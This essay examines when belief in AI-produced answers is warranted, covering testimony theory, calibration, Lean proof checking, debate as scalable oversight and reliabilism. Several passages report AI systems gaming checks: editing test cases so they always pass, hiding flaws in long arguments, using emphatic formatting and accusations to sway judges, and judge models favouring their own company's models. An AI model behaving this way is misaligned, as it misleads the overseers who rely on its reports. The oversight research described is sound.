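# Warranted Trust in What AI Systems Say: Checking the Claim or Vetting the Source

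## What it means to take an AI's word for something

In philosophy, testimony is a statement offered as true that a hearer may believe on the speaker's word. People know their own dates of birth, and nearly everything they know of history, because somebody told them. Much of what people are told now comes from AI systems, and often they have no way to check it. Philosophers have not settled what would make it reasonable to believe these systems. The same question about human witnesses is older, and David Hume and Thomas Reid gave opposing answers to it in the eighteenth century.

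A pharmacist filling two prescriptions for a customer asks an AI system whether the drugs interact, and it says they do not. She can check the claim itself by looking the pair up in a drug reference before she hands anything over. She can vet the source by asking how often the system gets such questions right. She might also want to know which person or company would take the blame if the customer came to harm. Or she can ask who has audited the system and rely on the auditor's judgment. A working pharmacist probably does some mixture of these, but not every method is available in every case. A drug may be too new for the reference book, or a system may have a fine record but nobody who is accountable for its advice.

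### What entitles a hearer to believe

Hardly anyone in the philosophical debate doubts that people gain knowledge from what others tell them. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), the disagreement is over how and when this happens.

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent grounds for believing a speaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines the view, she is justified if and only if she meets two conditions. She must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated "defeater", meaning no standing evidence that the testimony is false or probably false. On this view, testimony "reduces" to perception, memory and inference, because she hears the words, remembers how such reports have turned out, and infers that this one is likely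 to be true.

The view goes back at least to Hume, who in *Of Miracles* (1748) traced belief in witnesses to "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Experience has taught us that people have tolerable memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught in a lie. Hume thought nobody would trust a witness at all without having learned this. These lessons are about human beings, so the pharmacist cannot simply carry them over to a machine. On Hume's principle, she or someone else would first have to observe how often the machine is right.

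How much the pharmacist must observe depends on what she has to establish. Global reductionists want her to have reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, a leading modern critic of this view, raised two objections. Anyone who tries to confirm that people mostly tell the truth will end up checking Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, so the confirmation is either circular or endless. Also, nobody has time to verify enough history, medicine and biology in person. Elizabeth Fricker added that testimony is too mixed a category to have one reliability, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. Her objection applies strongly to AI systems. A single system answers questions on almost anything, so the pharmacist can learn little about its reliability on drug interactions from its average score across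 all topics.

Local reductionists require only that a listener have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. This requirement is easier to meet, but critics say it still excludes too many ordinary cases. A three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet seems entitled to follow them.

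Non-reductionists hold that a hearer has a presumptive right to believe what a speaker says, so long as she has no undefeated reason for doubt. In *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid argued that nature gives people matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others say. His evidence was that children start out trusting without limit and become less trusting with experience, whereas trust that came from reasoning and experience would be weakest in infancy and grow with age. He also thought that most people could not find reasons for a thousandth of what they are told, so requiring reasons would leave them nearly unteachable. Coady defends a modern version, in which a person may rely on testimony, as on perception, unless there is reason to doubt it.

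Critics of this view offer cases where default belief looks foolish. In one of Jennifer Lackey's, aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but she has no reason to believe it either, since she knows nothing about the aliens' honesty or even whether their marks mean what English words mean. The example was fanciful when Lackey published it in 2008, but people now routinely read fluent English from sources whose workings they don't understand. Reid's argument helps less with such sources than it first seems to, because his default depends on a match between two human dispositions, the speaker's to tell the truth and the hearer's to believe. Someone would have to show that an AI system has anything equivalent to the speaker's disposition.

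Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, called the presumptive right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible" and argued that hearers must always monitor them. On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy about a particular utterance if she is sincere and is competent on the point, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Monitoring is a constant alertness, much of it unconscious, that lets the hearer notice any signs of lying or confusion. It does not require a background check. While monitoring, the hearer may assume by default that the speaker is sincere, and that she is competent on matters people hardly ever get wrong, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of what this speaker is good at. Fricker adds that a fuller account would also consider how much is at stake, since people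 are slower to accept a claim without credentials when an error would matter more.

Drug interactions are plainly not a subject on which a speaker gets default trust, since a wrong answer could do serious harm. Fricker's account is also hard to apply to the pharmacist. Fricker holds that the best way to assess a speaker is to form a small psychological theory of why she would say this here and now, and that extrapolating from her past accuracy is second best. The pharmacist has much less of a theory of the AI system than of the colleague beside her, and text on a screen has no tone of voice, so she falls back on the system's record. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) draws on psychological research into how well people detect deception, and argues that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. If that is right, the pharmacist loses less than Fricker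 would think, because the skill she cannot use on a machine is not much use on people either.

Lackey's own proposal is that the hearer needs enough positive reasons that her belief is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter. Whether the belief is a good one therefore depends partly on what the source is actually like, not just on the hearer.

### Relying, trusting and deserving trust

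To rely on something is to act or reason as if it will not fail. Most philosophers think trust involves more than that, and they usually explain the difference by what happens when trust or reliance fails. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed. If a friend lies to her, she has been betrayed. Baier explained the difference by goodwill, which a clock does not have. To trust a person is to depend on her goodwill and to accept being vulnerable to its limits.

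On that account nobody can, strictly speaking, trust an AI system, however often they consult it. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) also deny that AI output is testimony in the full sense. In *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, they compare it to a speedometer: a driver relies on the device, but if it fails she has no one to reproach, as she would if a doctor missed a common disease. Other theorists require less for trust. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, people trust whenever they judge the risk of relying on someone to be low, regardless of why the other party comes through. Jones objects that such views lose the difference between trust and mere reliance. The pharmacist does not need that distinction to decide whether to act on the answer. It matters to whether she would be entitled to feel betrayed afterwards, which is a question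 about blame.

She does need to distinguish trust, which is her attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. She can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or withhold trust from one that is. Both also concern particular tasks, so a system that deserves trust on common drug pairs may deserve none on doses for newborns.

### Trust that follows trustworthiness

Philosophers use "warranted" in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust calls trust "justified" when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and "well-grounded" when the trusted party is trustworthy. Trust can be one without being the other. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021) proposed a definition of warranted trust in AI that requires a connection between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness.

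One account of trust in AI begins with a "contract", an explicit or implicit statement of what the system should do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts vulnerability to what it does, which requires that she see some risk. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. "Causes" is used in the interventionist sense, meaning that someone could, at least in theory, change her trust by changing the system's ability to keep the contract.

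Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded systems tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the two go together, but the interface does nothing to make the predictions right. A user won over by the interface would go on trusting if someone quietly made the model worse, and her trust is therefore unwarranted even while the model is good. The definition yields a three-step test:

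1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose the pharmacist's vendor swaps in a model that misses twice as many drug interactions but leaves the screen unchanged. If she consults it just as readily a year later, her confidence had little to do with how well the model catches interactions.

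*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses a grid of four categories, based on whether people trust the system and whether it deserves trust: warranted trust, unwarranted trust, warranted distrust and unwarranted distrust. The grid is useful but can mislead, because it counts a user's trust as warranted even if she trusts a good system only for its looks, which the causal definition would not. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) avoids this problem by allowing that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as with this user, who comes to no harm until the model changes.

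Taken literally, the causal definition is very easy to meet. Almost anyone's trust would collapse if the answers turned to gibberish, so almost anyone's trust responds to some possible change in trustworthiness. The amount measured in step three therefore matters more than whether trust responds at all, and the most important test is whether trust changes with errors that the user cannot see for herself. For that to happen, she needs some way to learn of the errors. Jacovi and colleagues describe two. Intrinsic trust comes from following the system's reasoning and finding that it matches good reasoning on the subject, as a patient might credit a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses. The philosophical literature on AI calls such evidence reliability indicators. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic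 trust as "trust in the evaluation scheme", so the question for a pharmacist who trusts a test score becomes whether the test cases resemble her customers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether to believe a particular answer. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows users that the model does well on some kinds of cases and badly on others, they can tell which answers to accept, even though its accuracy has not changed.

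A system can supply such a pattern itself by stating how confident it is in each answer. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose three systems each answer twenty questions about drug interactions, ten with 90 percent confidence and ten with 70 percent, and each gets sixteen right.

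| System | Right out of ten at 90% | Right out of ten at 70% | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | Exact | Modest |
| B | 8 | 8 | Ten points off at each level | None |
| C | 10 | 6 | Ten points off at each level | Strongest of the three |

A pharmacist who accepts the confident answers and looks up the rest lets one error through with A, two with B and none with C. C is the best system for her, although A is better calibrated. A system that put 80 percent on all twenty answers and got sixteen right would even have perfect calibration and no discrimination. In practice, ten answers at each confidence level are also too few to judge calibration reliably. A system whose 90 percent answers are right nine times in ten over the long run will, by chance alone, get eight or fewer right out of ten about a quarter of the time.

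Users can be well or badly calibrated too, depending on how closely their trust tracks what the system can do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's verdicts on skin lesions, fifteen cases each, and compared their trust ratings with the system's performance on those cases. Participants' calibration did not improve over the fifteen cases. Only a warning about the system's limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. However, the researchers did not tell participants the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. Many AI users are in a similar position. The pharmacist, for example, may never hear what happened to the customer.

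### Claims or sources

Anyone who decides which AI outputs to accept and act on faces the pharmacist's choice many times over, because careful checking takes time and some outputs are beyond their ability to check. If the pharmacist looks up every pair of drugs, the reference book justifies her belief and the system's word adds nothing. Fricker built her definition of trustworthiness around this point: a hearer who already knows that a claim is true can trivially work out that the speaker was right to assert it, and may still know nothing about the speaker. If the pharmacist looks up nothing, she needs grounds for confidence in the source, and a record of accuracy exists only because somebody checked particular claims. Fricker accepts that many separate confirmations can add up to evidence about a speaker more generally. Claim checking and source vetting therefore overlap, and the disagreement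 is over how far a record built from answers people could check justifies trusting answers they cannot check.

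## The case for checking each claim

Anyone who can test a statement can ignore the character of whoever made it. For example, a person can check a sudoku solution against the rules even if it comes from a liar. She does not need to know why the source gave that answer, which helps with AI systems because hardly anyone can explain well why they produce the answers they do. It also does not matter whether the vendor has switched to a worse model since last month, because she is testing the answer itself. If she relied on the source's record instead, she could accept a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

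The pharmacist still has to trust the editors of her drug reference, so hers is a less pure example of claim checking than the sudoku. The argument for checking claims is strongest when the checker doesn't have to trust someone else's word and when testing an answer takes much less work than finding it.

### Easy to check, hard to do

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Jason Wei, 2025) describes how some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A hard sudoku can take an hour of trial and error to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9.

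More or less the only way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again, so an AI system's answer saves no work for someone who insists on checking it. Fact-checking an essay may even take longer than writing it did. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. Reading a stranger's code for mistakes is slow, but a programmer with a thorough set of test cases can quickly check any number of submitted programs. But the tests catch only the errors they cover, and the source must not have access to them. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for instance by editing the test cases so that they always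 pass.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can confirm each one. The idea, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it, is "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". OpenAI and Anthropic both use a proof checker called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

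A person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language. The proof usually consists of "tactics", commands that fill in routine reasoning. Lean expands these into a complete chain of logical steps and passes the chain to its kernel, a small program that accepts it only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or axioms. A faulty tactic does little harm, since the kernel should reject any bad steps it generates. The kernel would also accept a correct proof however it was found, even if somebody had typed it at random.

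In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables, or their opposites, and requires at least one of the three to be true. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. As with a sudoku, testing a proposed solution is quick, but the obvious way to find one is to try all 2ⁿ possibilities. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, so none can do fundamentally better than trying every possibility.

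OpenAI's algorithm is faster than that. Ignoring a much smaller factor, its running time is 2 raised to an exponent of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So for any positive *c*, the algorithm needs fewer than 2 to the power *cn* steps when *n* is large enough, and the hypothesis is false.

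Nobody could have found this out by running the program, because the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store, as Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). The result rests on proof alone, and an AI system wrote the first proof to appear. OpenAI published a version for Lean along with the paper. Two days later, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then Anthropic had released its own refutation, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

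Fortnow was taking other people's word for it, as mathematicians often do. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he names famous theorems whose proofs he gave up on fully understanding, and remarks that "sometimes you have to trust the authors". Lean lets anyone with the files rerun the check, including people who could never follow the argument. Formal checking is also stricter than peer review. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers along the way.

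### What a checked proof leaves to trust

A Lean proof can be valid and still prove the wrong thing. Lean's reference manual explains that Lean can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but not whether the statement is the one people intended. For the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, somebody has to read the formal definitions of a formula, a machine and a running time, and decide whether they match the ordinary 3-SAT problem and a realistic count of steps. If the definitions let the machine do unlimited work in a single step, Lean would still accept a valid proof, but the theorem would be worthless.

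Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though for a weaker bound than the paper's. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the formal version has (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but a reader who heard only that Lean had verified the result could easily think it had verified the paper's exact bound.

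Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, its agents wrote some 13 million lines of code, but the theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Statements of theorems about computation are harder to check because they depend on exact definitions of a machine and its running time. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a claim about running time that is very complicated to formalize in Lean, though it was so obvious that he never mentioned it in his written proof. A reader needs to know both Lean and the subject to judge whether the definitions are right.

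The reader must also trust the checker. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. According to their release note (2026), Ramana Kumar discovered it. He had used it to pass off a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the same files. It had a different bug, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. Six days before fixing the bug Kumar found, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug (2026), which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

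Separate checkers protect well against accidents, because two teams of programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. They protect less well against a prover who looks for a different flaw in each, as Kumar did. But anyone who reviewed his proof could see the cheat, including the AI model Claude, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. The same post describes a wager on whether an incorrect proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

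Lean's developers treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommend a stricter procedure for them. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem in one file, and the prover submits the proof in another. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, confirms that the two theorems match exactly, and runs several kernels on the result. The character of the source therefore matters a little even here, because it determines how thorough the check has to be. A user still assumes that Lean's logic is sound, that the isolation holds, that no bug affects every kernel at once, and that the theorem in the first file is the right one. These assumptions are much easier to defend than an assumption about an AI system's honesty, because they concern a theorem and programs that strangers can inspect.

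### Supervising answers people could not produce

Few of the questions people ask AI systems can be answered with a formal proof. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people supervise answers they could not have produced themselves. Samuel Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his work at New York University and Anthropic, described the approach as using "human supervision as a source of trust". He hoped that whenever people relied on an answer, a human would at some point have fully understood why it was correct. People would then be using the model as a tool and deferring to it very little. Bowman was content to leave many questions unresolved as long as the answers people did get were right.

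His group worked on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In Bowman's version:

1. A human judge has to choose between two answers to a question, and two AI models know more about the subject than she does.
2. Each model argues for one of the answers, whether or not it is the right one.
3. The models back up their factual claims with evidence that the judge can check, such as a quotation or a piece of code she can run, and they criticize each other's claims.
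4. The judge states how confident she is in each answer. If neither side has made a full case, she can stay at 50-50.
5. Training rewards each model according to the judge's confidence in its side, so both learn to win.

The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to a small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system submits a large change to a program. A second model objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second replies that the trace misdescribes a library the function calls. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true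 one at every step, but experiments have to settle whether it is.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported the idea of debate with a theorem and a small experiment. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes questions such as who can force a win in many board games. If she checked a proof on her own, she could settle only problems in NP, such as 3-SAT, whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked. Computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE. In the experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

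Later experiments used long stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not, except for short excerpts the debaters chose to show them. In 2023 researchers at New York University hired members of the university's debate team to play every role. Judges were right about 84 percent of the time, some ten percentage points more often than when they questioned a single adviser who was paid to argue for one answer. Bowman found the result reassuring but also worrying, because after months of practice judges were still confidently wrong 6 or 7 percent of the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges got 88 percent of the questions right, compared with 60 percent without a debate, and weaker AI judges got 76 percent, compared with 48.

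Those judges had not been shown the story, but they could easily have understood it. Judging a debate about chemistry without knowing chemistry is probably harder, and the newest results are less impressive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3 percent accuracy before a debate to 57.6 percent after it. Weaker AI judges did better with debate in some settings and worse in others. Human accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so it is no evidence that the benefit carries over between topics.

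The gap in ability between judge and debaters matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Flaws hidden in long arguments

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose a model defends a false answer with a thousand-step argument that has exactly one wrong step, and neither debater can tell which step it is. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, he will almost always pick a sound one, and the judge will side with his opponent. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated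 arguments problem" in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments that were not designed to produce it. The judge cannot reject every long argument she cannot follow, because correct answers sometimes need them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to deal with this. In their protocol, the first debater, Alice, still splits her claim into subclaims, but the second, Bob, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins. In the thousand-step case, he could rate every step 99.9 percent likely. If he treats the steps as independent, the probability for the whole argument is about 37 percent, and Alice cannot show that any single rating is unreasonable.

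The researchers proved that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average while using about as much computing power as she does. But some correct arguments lose as well. Alice can count on winning with a true claim only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would not change the conclusion much. A correct argument with a thousand steps, all of which have to hold, may well be unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also disclose that the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

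The newest protocol, from Li and colleagues in October 2026, makes the idea of stability easier to see. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and she lists two thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so she has misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. Those papers are all on her list, so each time Bob picks a listed paper at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. Eleven independent picks would catch her about 96 percent of the time.

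Now suppose she says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. A single misrepresented paper could change the answer, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can show that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. Li and colleagues think this restriction is reasonable because an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments should not fail if one of them is slightly off. Their protocol also has a stronger guarantee than the earlier one, because honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, not just on average.

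Both proofs treat human judgment as an "oracle", meaning that whatever the judge decides about the smallest questions counts as the truth, but real judges can be wrong. Bowman asked in 2023 whether human judges might have blind spots that no training would remove, and whether the simplest argument for some answers might be too complex for any judge. He planned to train judges on questions with known answers and then have them decide much harder ones. This plan also depends on their skill carrying over to the harder questions, and the 2026 human experiment offers little support for that.

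AI judges have weaknesses too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested an extra turn in which the first model could answer its critic. The extra turn helped weaker judges more, and nearly made up for their weakness. But the first model also used it for bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

### Claims that resist checking

Wei lists several properties that make a task easy to verify. For example, everyone agrees on what a good answer is, and a checker can test an answer within seconds. He thinks the same properties make it easy to train AI systems on the task. If he is right, training will tend to improve answers least where readers are least able to check them.

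A forecast has a definite answer, but it arrives too late to help anyone decide whether to act on the forecast. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecast's quality. If an AI system tells the pharmacist that a drug shortage has a 70 percent chance of ending by March, and it continues into April, the forecast may still have been a good one. Only a long run of forecasts can show how well calibrated the system is, and a pharmacist who relies on that record is judging the source rather than checking the claim.

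Judgments have no agreed answer to check them against. For example, whether a small gain in survival is worth constant nausea depends partly on what the patient cares about. A debate between two models could expose a false statement about how common the nausea is, but the models could agree on every fact and the judge would still have to weigh those facts.

Summaries of evidence are more like the 900-digit sum. If the pharmacist asks for a summary of forty drug trials, she can confirm it fully only by reading the trials, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Quotations help her a little, since she can look up whether the quoted words appear in a trial report, but they do not tell her whether that trial was typical. She could instead sample a few trials, as Bob does, if the summary makes a definite claim such as that two thirds of them found no interaction. (How many she could afford to check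 is a question of cost.)

However, sampling covers only the trials that the system listed, so it cannot reveal any that are missing. Omissions are hard to detect because every statement on the page may be true. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then writes up the most surprising one. That statistic could be calculated correctly and still mislead. Formal proofs avoid this problem because leaving something out does not make a proven theorem less true. In other cases, debate partly helps because the opposing model gains by pointing out what is missing, but neither model can tell the judge about an unpublished trial that it has not seen.

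## The case for judging the source by its reliability

A pharmacist who has no time to read forty drug trials can still ask how often an AI system's earlier summaries were accurate. If nearly all of them were, it seems reasonable for her to accept the next one. People trust thermometers and weather forecasts in much the same way, though few could explain how either works.

Alvin Goldman gave this habit a philosophical basis in 1979 with process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs, though it can sometimes fail. Goldman illustrates the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine that will still be there, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

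### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Many computations have too many steps for anyone to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its result. If justification required knowing them, scientists would rarely be justified in believing a computer simulation's result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that a researcher is justified in believing the result if the simulation is reliable, whether or not she can trace the steps that produced it. They call this view computational reliabilism.

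Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by requiring a researcher to give reasons if she calls a testing method reliable, though she can believe the result without following the computation. Standard process reliabilism does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable, which makes it hard to explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their methods. The reasons matter because one bad component can spoil a result. For example, a simulation of housing segregation that starts from a random arrangement of households cannot be trusted if its random-number generator is faulty. Reliability therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

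They describe four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and look for results that they share. For example, one team simulated a flu epidemic in Italy in two ways, first person by person and then as populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10 percent more of the population affected. The team had better grounds for believing the timing than the size.
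- A history of successes and failures. Someone designing a simulated computer network can choose a ring or a star layout by looking at how each has performed before.
- Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions and notice when a result falls outside the expected range. Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source in most fields because experts can be idiosyncratic, but it counts for more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

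Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the account to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types of reliability indicator.

Technical performance covers accuracy, testing and the handling of errors. Durán's example of bad indicators is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism in case the software failed. An inspector could have looked for all these faults without understanding every line of the program.

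The second type concerns how well a system fits established science. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had not simply memorized the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any research on crime. Its score shows only that the two sets of photographs differed somehow, not that criminals have distinctive faces.

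Durán's third type is social, and includes replication and open debate among scientists. Researchers used an AI system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The first team largely accepted the warning, and later laboratory tests supported the drug. The debate helped establish which patients the system's suggestion was good for, which scientists could not have learned from the system's technical performance.

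Durán acknowledges that he has not worked out how to weigh these indicators or what to do when they conflict. His account therefore gives the pharmacist no way to choose between a system with excellent test scores but little outside scrutiny and one with poor scores but extensive scrutiny.

Often the process that matters includes a person. The customer at the counter receives advice from the pharmacist and the AI system together, so he cares about how often the pair are right. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) treats such a team as a single process. The team achieves "complementarity" on a set of cases if it makes less error than either the human or the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a history of complementarity is a strong indicator that the team is reliable, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient.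 It isn't necessary because a pharmacist who always deferred to a perfect AI system would be very reliable, even though no team can beat such a system. Nor is it enough, since a pharmacist who is right 40 percent of the time and a system that is right 45 percent of the time achieve complementarity at 50 percent, which is still too unreliable to help the customer. Better results overall can also hide worse results for one group of patients.

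Complementarity, where a human-AI team outperforms both the human and the AI working alone, is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams often beat humans alone but did not, on average, beat the better of the human or the AI alone. On prediction tasks, the teams did significantly worse than the better of the two. A pharmacist using a system may therefore perform worse than the system did alone in testing.

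### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Most users cannot inspect software or follow a scientific debate. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. A pharmacist faces much the same problem when two AI systems give opposite answers about a new drug. She is unlikely to settle the question herself because experts know so much more, as even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use instead.

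A layperson can listen to the experts' arguments. Even if she cannot judge the premises, she may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have both. They are worse signs in AI systems, which can write fluently whether or not they are right. Unanswered objections are better evidence, and judges in the debate experiments could use them.

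She can ask whether other experts agree. This is the kind of evidence most likely to mislead her when the source is an AI, and it is discussed more fully below.

Someone deciding whether to trust a source can consult "meta-experts", who assess other experts or award them credentials. A medical degree is useful evidence because someone who passes the exams has usually learned a good deal that the exams did not cover. Exam results are weaker evidence of this for AI. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, cite the MetaMedQA benchmark, on which models that did well on standard medical questions could still be poor at noticing that none of the answers offered was correct. The meta-experts are often AI models too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models grade one another and found that each judge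 overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. When the judge shared a model's mistake, it marked the mistake as correct.

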